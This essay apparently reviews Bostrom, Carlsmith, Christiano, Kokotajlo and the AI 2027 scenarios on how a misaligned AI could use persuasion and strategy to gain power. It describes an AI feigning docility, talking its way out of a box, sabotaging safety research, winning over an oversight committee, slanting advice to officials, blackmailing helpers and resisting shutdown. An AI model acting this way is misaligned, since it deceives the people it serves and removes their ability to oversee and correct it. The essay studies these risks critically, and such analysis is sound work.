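# Social and political skill as a route to power for misaligned AI

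## Strategizing and social manipulation in Bostrom's Superintelligence

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Some researchers worry that a capable enough system of this kind could bring about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, by force or by other means. Several arguments for this possibility depend heavily on social and political skill. In these arguments, the system persuades people, makes allies, wins the trust of officials and plans better than its opponents.

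Anyone who argues this way has the fairly difficult task of explaining how software could get power over people. A computer program has no body. It cannot legally own property, sign contracts or hold office, and the people who run its hardware can switch it off.

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a superintelligence, a system far beyond human level in virtually every intellectual field, could take control of the world if it had that goal. Joseph Carlsmith later drew on Bostrom's detailed answer in a report on power-seeking AI, meaning AI that tries to gain or keep resources, influence or control because they help with almost any goal. Bostrom leaves the question of motive to chapter 7, where he argues that almost any goal could give a machine a reason to seek power. A machine whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi has a reason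 to stay switched on, since it calculates nothing once it is off, and a reason to acquire more computers.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for control and asks whether a given AI system has the skills for each. A system that excels at one of them by a wide enough margin has what he calls a superpower. He uses this approach instead of IQ because an IQ score would not tell us what an AI could do. Human scores are informative because there is data on how people with IQs of 130 and 90 fare at school and at work. No such data exists for machines, and an AI with an IQ of 6,455, his hypothetical example, might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions superbly and do little else.

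| Task | Skills | What it would give an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Greater intelligence, by its own work |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion, manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, sway over states and organizations |
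| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computers, money, infrastructure, escape |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Paid intellectual work of many kinds | Wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

Strategizing is the skill of choosing actions now that raise the chances of reaching a distant goal. It differs from ordinary planning because opponents, such as a security team or a government, react. A strategist therefore has to guess what they will notice, when they will notice it and what they will do then. Bostrom says little about how a machine would manage this, but he does say that anyone imagining its plan should assume the AI would not adopt one so stupid that present-day humans could foresee its failure. This rule is reasonable and excludes many science fiction plots, but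 it also makes claims about the AI's strategizing hard to test. If a critic finds a hole in a particular plan, a defender can always answer that the AI would have found it too.

Chapter 5 describes a more concrete advantage while discussing why human groups seldom seize power even when they could. If sixty people in a group of a hundred disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Each of the sixty has reason to fear being excluded next, and so to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom argues that a single unified AI system would not have this problem. Presumably some of it would come back once the system worked through human allies, who can quarrel, defect or talk to the police.

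Social manipulation covers modelling people, individually and in groups, and then persuading or manipulating them. Bostrom describes three uses for it. An AI could recruit human supporters and use their resources, such as labor, money and legal standing. A "boxed" AI, kept on an isolated computer, could persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. And an AI could persuade states and organizations to adopt some course of action. He puts these in one row of a table, but they differ greatly in difficulty. The gatekeepers may be a handful of people who talk with the system every day, while a state has thousands of officials who check one another's work, many of whom will never talk with it.

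Bostrom defines a superpower relative to the abilities of others. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the system with its strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, and security experts, respectively. For the other three superpowers, the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. He concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. This is less obvious for social manipulation than he makes it sound, because two rival systems could each be far more persuasive than any human they talk to. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, applies the higher, civilization-wide standard to all six. On that reading, a system would have to out-persuade and out-plan all the world's governments, parties and companies combined, including any AI they use.

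Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review of the book, reports that the economist Robin Hanson doubts one system could get so far ahead. Hanson thinks intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else. If he is right, a persuasive misaligned system would face other systems about as good, some of them working for the people it was trying to fool.

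### What the two skills do in the takeover scenario

Bostrom divides his takeover scenario into four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence, though human programmers still do most of the work. His account of this phase includes neither social manipulation nor strategizing, but he remarks elsewhere in the chapter that a system already strong at strategizing could manoeuvre to become the one that programmers choose to improve.

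The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement then makes it better at improving itself, so its abilities grow rapidly. The superpower driving this growth is intelligence amplification, which the system uses to develop the other five, including strategizing and social manipulation.

During covert preparation, the AI relies mostly on strategizing and social manipulation. It uses strategizing to make a robust long-term plan, which may include hiding how capable it has become and pretending to be docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it persuades the gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or hacks its way out. Once online, it can act in the physical world by persuading human collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands". It can also hack robots and automated laboratories, or make money online and use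 it to buy services and influence.

The overt implementation phase starts when the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy. It might attack humanity with a weapon it has developed and spread in advance. Bostrom's examples include tiny factories that release nerve gas worldwide at a preset time. Or it might ignore people and destroy their habitat through enormous construction projects. Persuasion no longer plays a part in this phase, and strategizing matters mainly through the plan the AI made earlier.

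At this point Bostrom allows, in a single sentence, that a superintelligence might attain power without inventing new weapons, by "hijacking political processes", manipulating financial markets, biasing information flows or hacking into existing weapons. But he thinks these routes may be needlessly slow, because they run at the speed of human minds and bodies, while machinery the AI built itself could operate at molecular speed. In his main scenario, then, the AI uses social skill mostly to obtain that machinery.

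A misaligned AI may not even need much social skill to gain power, since one pliable accomplice would probably be enough. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them. It then finds one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins assemble into a crude nanotechnology, which builds a better one, and so on. Bostrom points out that this requires no more than human-level persuasion, since gullible internet users follow strangers' instructions every day.

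The nanotechnology route requires so little social skill from the AI that it is hard to deny a machine could have enough. But its success then depends almost entirely on the nanotechnology. If a reader doubts that anyone, however clever, could get from a few vials to world-changing machines without long and conspicuous experiments, only the political route remains, and that requires far more than one accomplice.

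In Chapter 5, Bostrom considers what a frontrunner might do with a great technological lead. He first imagines a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without anybody getting hurt. With a still greater lead, he suggests, the frontrunner might get other nations to disarm voluntarily by persuasion alone, winning over most of their people through an "extremely effectively designed advertising and propaganda campaign" in praise of global unity. If the aim were to benefit everybody, say through a fair world government, he is not sure there would be a cogent moral objection. The frontrunner here can be a country, so the passage is not specifically about misaligned AI, though a machine could presumably run the same campaign for worse ends. Bostrom offers no argument that such a campaign is possible, and in his account winning over the world's population takes a bigger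 lead than painlessly disarming it.

### The clever but awkward machine

Superintelligence (2014) argues that an AI good enough at improving itself has every other intellectual ability within its "indirect reach", because it can build the modules it lacks, including ones for empathy and political acumen. Bostrom expected an objection many people would have made at the time, that computers are bad with people. He says we picture a superintelligence as a very clever nerd because the computers we know calculate well but miss social context, and because people who are good with computers are often nerds themselves. He grants that this picture might roughly fit a young seed AI, whose essential skills are programming, mathematics and the like.

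The picture of AI as socially awkward is less natural now that so many people talk with AI systems and researchers can measure how persuasive those systems are. Indirect reach still matters to the argument because it is how a system would get from its existing social skill to the far greater skill that the larger schemes would need. Bostrom thinks a system could also use strategizing and social manipulation together to acquire the remaining superpowers.

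Bostrom makes that last claim, however, about a situation without competing agents, where a system can take its time and a modest set of abilities is enough. A takeover, by definition, has opponents. People may notice what the system is doing and stop it while it is still acquiring political skill, and other systems may be improving too. Indirect reach therefore shows that social ineptness need not be permanent, but not that the system would have time to overcome it. This is why Bostrom cares so much about how fast self-improvement would go.

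### From intelligence to power

Bostrom opens Chapter 6 by claiming that humans dominate the Earth because our brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. He infers that anything much more intelligent than us would plausibly be extremely powerful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects this inference in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He points out that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared, and it brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse. Davis also complains that Bostrom treats intelligence as "virtual omnipotence" that includes the ability to manipulate people psychologically, so that the machine can outwit eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved.

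The best answer to this is *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. Humans are far from omnipotent but still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need no more than that over us. The elephant is a poor guide because the differences between mammals' brains have little in common with the advantages engineers could give a machine. Speed is the clearest example. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human scientist could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. That is a very large advantage, even if running faster only saves time, as Davis had objected.

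This seems right about research but much less convincing about persuasion. A system that thinks a million times faster than a senator still has to wait for the senator to answer an email. It can use the wait to prepare and to write to many other senators, but trust and coalitions grow at a human pace. MIRI makes a similar allowance for science, where a breakthrough might have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. In the same reply, MIRI lists questions that the whole argument depends on, including whether other abilities would keep up with the ones that "explode" or lag far behind. A system might race ahead in programming while its grasp of psychology improved slowly. People might then catch it while it was formidable but still socially clumsy.

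Davis also raises an objection specific to social manipulation. He argues that a master manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, since anyone who seems completely amoral manipulates badly, and he asks why it should be hard to make an AI with that understanding behave morally. MIRI replies that one can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. MIRI clearly has the better argument, since a con artist knows very well what honest people expect. If anything, Davis's point strengthens the worry, because a system that understands morality well could use that understanding to look trustworthy.

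Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes the same step on different grounds. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that human power comes from shared and accumulated knowledge, better coordination and each person's place in society, rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. How much of that power someone can use depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or make them president. Humans may decline to do any of this for AI systems. People have reason to distrust systems whose values they cannot check, and the proceeds of the systems' work may go to their owners.

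The cleverest people do not run things now, either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent. Bostrom answers that differences between humans are trivial next to the gap between any human and a superintelligence. Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, machines reached amateur level in the 1950s and did not beat the world champion until 1997. If social skill followed the same pattern, AI systems would spend a long time at the level of good politicians before surpassing them all, and people would have time to adapt.

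Social skill may also have a ceiling. Grace notes that some tasks leave little room above the best human performance, and that it may not be possible to predict or manipulate human behaviour much better than we already can. People might soon learn to resist better advertisements, and brilliant machine prosecutors might face equally brilliant machine defenders. She is unsure about this, but guesses that there is usually a lot of room. In a contest, a system also needs only to be better than its opponents, even if all of them are near the ceiling.

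Grace concedes most of the main weakness in her case. She says AI systems are probably better placed than people to absorb humanity's stock of information and to coordinate with one another. She also thinks they might have substantial advantages in rapid interaction with humans and in fast-changing strategic situations, which are close to social manipulation and strategizing. Most importantly, a place in society is something people grant, and they can be persuaded to grant it. Grace sketches a future in which AI systems cannot vote or own property and almost everyone treats them with suspicion, yet they speak so movingly about their own suffering that there is a constant risk of people handing them power. In that future they are held back mainly by a widespread understanding of what they are after, and a system good at social manipulation would try to change that understanding.

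## Carlsmith's report: influence as one mechanism among eleven

Bostrom's main scenario depends on a single system that improves itself very quickly and then builds machinery nobody else has. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, assumes neither. Carlsmith thinks people could also lose control to many AI systems that compete with one another. He points out that chimpanzees have far less power than humans even though no single human rules the world. He worries about disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose control over their collective future.

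### The six premises

The argument concerns the years up to 2070, and its premises are roughly these:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
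4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.
6. Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that restates the argument, drops the conditions and treats the premises as separate claims. This simplification matters for the probabilities, because Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage. The paper also mentions that "disempowerment" can mean several things, and that a critic may doubt whether the most troubling of them will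 happen.

Carlsmith first brings in social skill when he defines a highly capable system as one that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples include political strategy, persuasion, manipulation, scientific research, engineering and hacking. A system doesn't need all of these skills, so he doesn't need to assume superintelligence. He says that even a specialist can be very dangerous, and that a system skilled at social manipulation "can turn an election".

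Carlsmith gives no evidence for the election claim, and it is more modest than it sounds, because changing the result of a close race might take only a few thousand votes and the winner would still face courts, a legislature and another election. He acknowledges that his definition is broad enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

The same reasoning suggests that developers could try to leave social skills out of their systems as a precaution. A system that is brilliant at one kind of science but bad at persuasion, hacking and military strategy seems much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer. But general systems have commercial advantages and may also be the easiest to build. Carlsmith's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text of all kinds before anyone adapted it to particular tasks. A model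 that learns from human writing in general will presumably learn something about persuading people too.

### Why people would hand over influence

Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer a species of chimpanzee significantly cleverer than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and give them food and entertainment in exchange for intellectual work. The chimps don't care about helping anyone and would seize power in some circumstances, for example to get more food. But with the right rewards they will produce vaccine designs, cures for cancer and highly effective political strategies.

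When a pandemic or an election campaign starts, some people will want the chimps' help badly enough to accept the risk. Candidates who refuse that help will lose senate races to rivals who use it. As more people use the chimps, the chimps gain real influence and encounter more situations in which seizing power would benefit them.

The chimps in this story don't have to persuade anybody. The candidates want to win, so they will hire a chimp even if they know it is untrustworthy. An election supports Carlsmith's argument particularly well because it is a contest. If both candidates hire chimps, the advantage may cancel out, but one of the chimps will still have helped the winner. But a chimp that advises a senator doesn't control the senator, who can ignore the advice or dismiss the chimp, at least until the next campaign.

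Carlsmith also thinks that whoever decides to deploy a system has strong reasons to be cautious. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies race to be first to market without an obvious collapse in safety, possibly because regulation and liability keep standards up. He therefore doesn't expect people to deliberately release systems that plainly misbehave. He worries mainly about systems that do well in every test and seek power later.

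Here the system's own social skill could matter a great deal. If it wants the influence that comes with deployment, it has a reason to seem useful and well behaved, and even to appeal to people's moral concern about how they treat it. Testers will be looking for this, and other AI systems may help them. But Carlsmith thinks that catching weak systems is poor evidence that testers can catch strong ones, since it is much easier to catch a child lying than an adult who is far cleverer than you.

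### Eleven mechanisms

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that affect whether a deployed misaligned system gains power: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, computing power, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labor, social influence, technology development, coordination and destructive capacity. The list draws on Bostrom's superpowers but includes resources as well as skills. Strategizing has no separate entry, presumably because all eleven require it.

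Human labor matters to an AI system that needs physical work done and has no machines to do it. Carlsmith names four ways such a system could get that labor. It could pay people, including those willing to do illegal things, or promise them wealth, power, health or happiness. It could also persuade them through highly optimized content, deception, or moral and ideological appeals, or coerce them with physical threats or blackmail.

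Payment requires money and coercion requires a weapon or a secret, but promises and persuasion require little more than a way to talk to people. Promises and persuasion would therefore probably matter most early on, before a system had acquired anything else. All of these methods would become less necessary for a takeover as flexible robot factories spread, because a system that controlled such factories would have much less use for human recruits.

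Carlsmith uses "social influence" to mean influence over public debate, law, institutions and particular powerful actors. An AI system could manipulate political and moral debate in its favour, as Russia tried to do in the 2016 US election. It could steer science and technology towards designs and automated infrastructure that it could later use. It could intervene in legal processes by lobbying, capturing regulators, or preventing certain kinds of monitoring and enforcement. It could weaken institutions by spreading confusion, conflict and mistrust, or by compromising governments, banks and police. It could also back particular actors, and Carlsmith's examples include political candidates, corporations, dictators and terrorists.

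Carlsmith offers these as illustrations and doesn't estimate how well any of them would work. The Russian example shows that a government thought the attempt was worth making, but it doesn't show that the attempt changed the result. Still, unlike money and computing power, several items on the list act directly on the people and institutions who would otherwise stop the system. For example, a regulator who trusts an AI is unlikely to examine its actions closely.

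### What stands in the way

Carlsmith gives the list partly to show that a system can seek power and fail to get it. He stresses that an AI that far outperforms the best individual people may not outperform the best human organizations equipped with the best technology. An AI might out-argue every lobbyist in Washington individually and still lose to an industry association with a large staff, long-standing relationships and plenty of money.

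The association would also have AI. Carlsmith expects future defenders to use AI systems to detect and resist bad behaviour, so a system's success depends on its opposition as well as its ability. He cites the engineer Drexler's distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A supercapability is an ability far beyond present human levels. A superpower, as in Bostrom's book, also requires being far ahead of rivals. An AI that writes better speeches than any human has a supercapability, but it doesn't have a superpower if every rival campaign has an equally good AI.

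This is a good reply to anyone who infers power directly from skill, but it works less well if the rival systems want some of the same things. Two super-persuasive systems working for opposing parties might cancel out each other's influence on tax policy while both nudging their parties towards giving AI systems more freedom. Carlsmith allows that misaligned systems with fairly different goals might coordinate against humans, in which case having many of them would be much less reassuring.

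People can also learn from failures. Carlsmith finds it plausible that misaligned systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will contain them each time. Bad incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Such restraint has some precedent, since countries have avoided human cloning, and nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

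He doesn't think we can count on it, though. More capable systems are better at judging which attempts people will detect, so the warnings may become rarer even if the problem remains. And people sometimes ignore clear warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. A system with social influence could make correction harder still by stirring up mistrust between governments that need to agree on a ban.

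### The arithmetic

Carlsmith puts a probability on each premise, given the ones before it, and multiplies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith estimates about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises.

If AI systems will be much better at gaining political influence than Carlsmith assumed, the disempowerment premise might deserve 60% rather than his 40%. That would raise the total from about 5.1% to 7.7%, though the 60% is only an illustration and not anybody's estimate. Even certainty about disempowerment would bring the total only to 12.8%, because the four premises before it have a joint probability of 13.5%. But a persuasive system might also be better at looking safe, which bears on the alignment premise. Raising that premise from 40% to 50%, with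 disempowerment at 60%, gives a total of 9.6%.

Other people have given very different numbers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the results of a project where the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) to review his argument.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
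| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave 1% when asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, which doesn't quite fit their separate answers. Their first four figures multiply to about 10%, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5%, so they largely agree with him about how likely a trillion dollars of damage is. They disagree with him most about whether the systems responsible would go on to disempower humanity. Replacing his figure for that premise with their 5% cuts his total from 5.1% to about 0.6%.

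Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

All of these figures are quite uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new numbers for the individual premises, so we can't tell whether he had raised his estimate for disempowerment or for an earlier premise.

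### Whether trying would be rational

A misaligned AI that could gain power might still decide that trying wasn't worth it. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, says his earlier report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs such a system would face. He now argues that for an attempted takeover to be rational, the system has to be able to make plans and stick to them, and it has to care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful.

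After that, the answer depends on how good its best alternative to a takeover is, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

A simplified formula shows how these fit together. Let B be the value to the AI of its best peaceful option, F the value of a failed attempt, and S the value of a successful one, minus whatever it dislikes about the steps involved. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile when

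pS + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F) / (S − F).

If success is worth 100, failure 0 and the peaceful option 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success. If the peaceful option is worth only 5, a 6% chance is enough.

Carlsmith thinks the older arguments could skip all this because they assumed that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the risk of failure hardly matters, and even a tiny gain is enough reason to try. Bostrom could therefore imagine an AI taking over the world to make sure it had really made one paperclip. Even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip would make the plan much less appealing.

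The number of routes to power also matters. Suppose training has given an AI a strong dislike of lying. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. If it can succeed only by lying to people or hacking data centers, the dislike may be enough to stop it. This is mildly encouraging about the political route, since much of it seems to require deception, but only if developers can instil such a dislike.

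Attempts at persuasion often carry little risk. A senator who rejects an AI's suggestion will not usually have it shut down, so the system could make many small bids for influence. Carlsmith notes that takeovers may begin this way, with systems that seek only somewhat more freedom or resources.

In the comments on the 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that takeover may be a bad choice even for an AI that doesn't share our values, because war is costly and risky and other AI systems would have reasons to fight back. The AI could instead campaign for the right to own its labor, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Erich Grunewald objected that similar considerations applied to early humans and Neanderthals, and the Neanderthals died out anyway. Barnett agreed that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out, but he denied that, without shared values, the more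 intelligent population will by default develop goals that lead to this.

Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the peaceful alternative is little comfort to anyone who fears AI control however it happens. Barnett replied that AI systems lawfully accumulating almost all the wealth would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. Cotton-Barratt was still alarmed, because systems that had gained power peacefully might then decide, also by legitimate means, to reduce people's rights and numbers until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve.

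Cotton-Barratt makes the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about social influence. Lobbying and most political persuasion are legal. A system good enough at both could get the law changed in its favour, and staying within the law would then restrain it very little.

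## How influence over people could become control

If an AI persuades a legislature to pass a law, a later legislature can repeal it, and a senator who takes an AI's advice can stop. To gain control, a misaligned AI would have to turn this kind of influence into power that people could no longer take back.

Several writers have described similar ways that might happen. The AI earns trust by being useful and finds people whose aims it can serve. It becomes an adviser they depend on and helps to shape the rules for AI. Eventually, removing it would mean losses that no one is willing to accept. The AI could fail at any of these steps.

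### Trust through usefulness

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes AI training as searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping the ones that score well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will also score well, because doing the task well is a good way to get influence.

Christiano expects that, early on, influence-seeking systems will do paid work, help people feel happy and make sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them. An honest system would do the same things, so we can learn little about a system's motives from how useful it is. Giving more responsibility to the systems that seem nice doesn't solve the problem, since seeming nice then becomes the best way to get responsibility.

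He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Developers change a system a little at a time, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If that happens reliably, even a system that is very good with people wouldn't use that skill to seek control.

The scenario also stops here if people can identify the influence-seeking systems. Christiano thinks they can identify them only while they, or their automated monitors, have information that those systems lack. But a monitor doesn't have to be cleverer overall. An auditor with access to the bank records can catch a much cleverer fraudster.

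In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, a weaker AI catches a stronger one. The fictional company OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a misaligned AI that is better at AI research than any human. An older model finds that Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Staff write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

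In the scenario AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Detection has worked reasonably well, but most of the committee has a strong reason to hope the system is safe. A second ending branches from this decision and leaves humans in control.

### Allies with aims of their own

People may work with an AI they don't fully trust if it can help them get something they want. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo looks for precedents in the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s and points out how few Europeans took part. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against an empire of several million people. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native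 allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque used local conflicts to seize ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, thinks better weapons explain only part of their success. He attributes much of the rest to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, and end with the advisers in charge.

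In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start with a small force because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and people tend to join the side they expect others to join.

Matthew Barnett objected that smallpox and other diseases were mainly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90% of their population, the empires would have been vastly stronger than the invaders on paper, and that Afonso had no epidemic to help him. Barnett answered that a society which loses so many people barely functions, and that Afonso mostly took trading ports. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that limit after reading three long histories.

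Barnett's point makes the American cases poor evidence of what cunning can do by itself. It weakens the point about alliances less, because Cortés couldn't have taken the city with 1,000 men alone. A reader of the talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, added that native peoples were themselves looking for allies against one another. The Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, were using him too. The reader also noted that the Spanish left most local power structures in place at first and took a very long time to establish direct control.

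So recruiting allies may be easier than it looks, and ruling them afterwards may be harder. An AI's allies may also own the computers it runs on and be able to switch it off, a power the Tlaxcalans didn't have over Cortés and the Spaniards.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines an AI, Agent-4, whose attempt to build an alliance only partly succeeds. The US President orders Agent-4's shutdown after another company's AI helps to test it. Copies survive abroad, and Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. They don't fully trust Agent-4, but they trust the US government even less. The US then shares computing power with governments that accept inspections, and its closest allies side with it.

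Agent-4 and a Chinese AI that has joined it estimate their chance of takeover at only 10%, so they instead make a deal that gives them three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth. This outcome depends on the generous assumption that one company has built an aligned AI of similar ability. But it illustrates how human allies could give a misaligned AI a lot of bargaining power without giving it control.

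### The adviser everyone uses

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee's vote leaves Agent-4 free to design its successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 secretly builds it to serve Agent-4's own interests. Agent-5 has access to the company's internal messages and quickly becomes better at office politics than any group of humans. It makes sure that no evidence that would alarm the committee appears, and it supplies evidence that encourages the committee to trust it.

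AI 2027 imagines an AI system, Agent-5, that has little trouble persuading its oversight committee to give it more autonomy, including over lobbying the government. The committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was still close behind.

By December 2027, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. Its advice is the best they have ever had, but Agent-5 slants it slightly and helps politicians trade favours in ways that suit its plans. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it almost always follows the rules. A few critics warn that it is gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence, and officials remember earlier AI scares that came to nothing.

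Agent-5 rarely has to change anyone's mind on something they care deeply about. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that a salesman with a reluctant customer is the wrong picture of persuasion. A politician whose AI has been right many times has good reason to believe it the next time. In the post's example, a politician ignores the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later reports that a longtime aide is disloyal, the politician sees no special reason to doubt it. Staff and outside reports seem to confirm the story, but their information came from the same AI.

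*Risks from AI persuasion*, an older post, describes the same route in more general terms. People who find an assistant reliable on questions they can check will also turn to it for answers they can't check. It argues that quick persuasion is less likely to work, because our ancestors had good reason to resist manipulation by strangers, so a short conversation shouldn't often change what people do about important things. Friends and spouses probably influence us more because they have much more time with us, and an AI assistant could have that time too.

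*Powerful misaligned AIs* accepts that a second AI might expose the lie about the aide, but notes that this AI would need a reason to speak up and access to the evidence. The politician might also dismiss the warning because AIs sometimes disagree. The post argues that politicians who distrust their AIs will work more slowly than rivals who trust theirs.

Trust can vary with the task, which weakens that last argument. A senator could let an AI draft every speech and still ask a human to investigate before firing anyone. This would take very little time, but it would help only if the investigator didn't rely on the same AI.

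### Changing the rules

A trusted AI adviser will eventually advise on how to regulate AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. Commanders reluctantly agree to take humans out of the loop, and Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and many regulations don't apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal that the AIs proposed. It replaces both countries' AIs with a joint successor, which serves those AIs rather than either country.

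Each of these changes has a public justification that many people would accept without any help from an AI. This makes the story more believable, but it also gives opponents claims they can check. Intelligence agencies can look for the Chinese weapons if they still have people and tools that don't depend on Agent-5. Businesses will also push back. Earlier in the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors lobby for rules to slow it down, but fail because the President is already on OpenBrain's side.

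Christiano describes how lawmaking could go wrong even if no AI is aiming at power. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't easily help Bob work out whether he should. A legislature that relies on systems trained this way may get laws that seem to solve problems, along with increasingly convincing explanations of why everything is going well. People could correct this for a while by choosing better measures, but he expects that to become too complicated for them.

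### When people can no longer withdraw

Christiano defines the point of no return as the point at which society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, influence-seeking systems do best by behaving well. After that, they give more weight to the influence they will have once the existing order has collapsed. He expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but the systems they rely on to do so ignore them as well.

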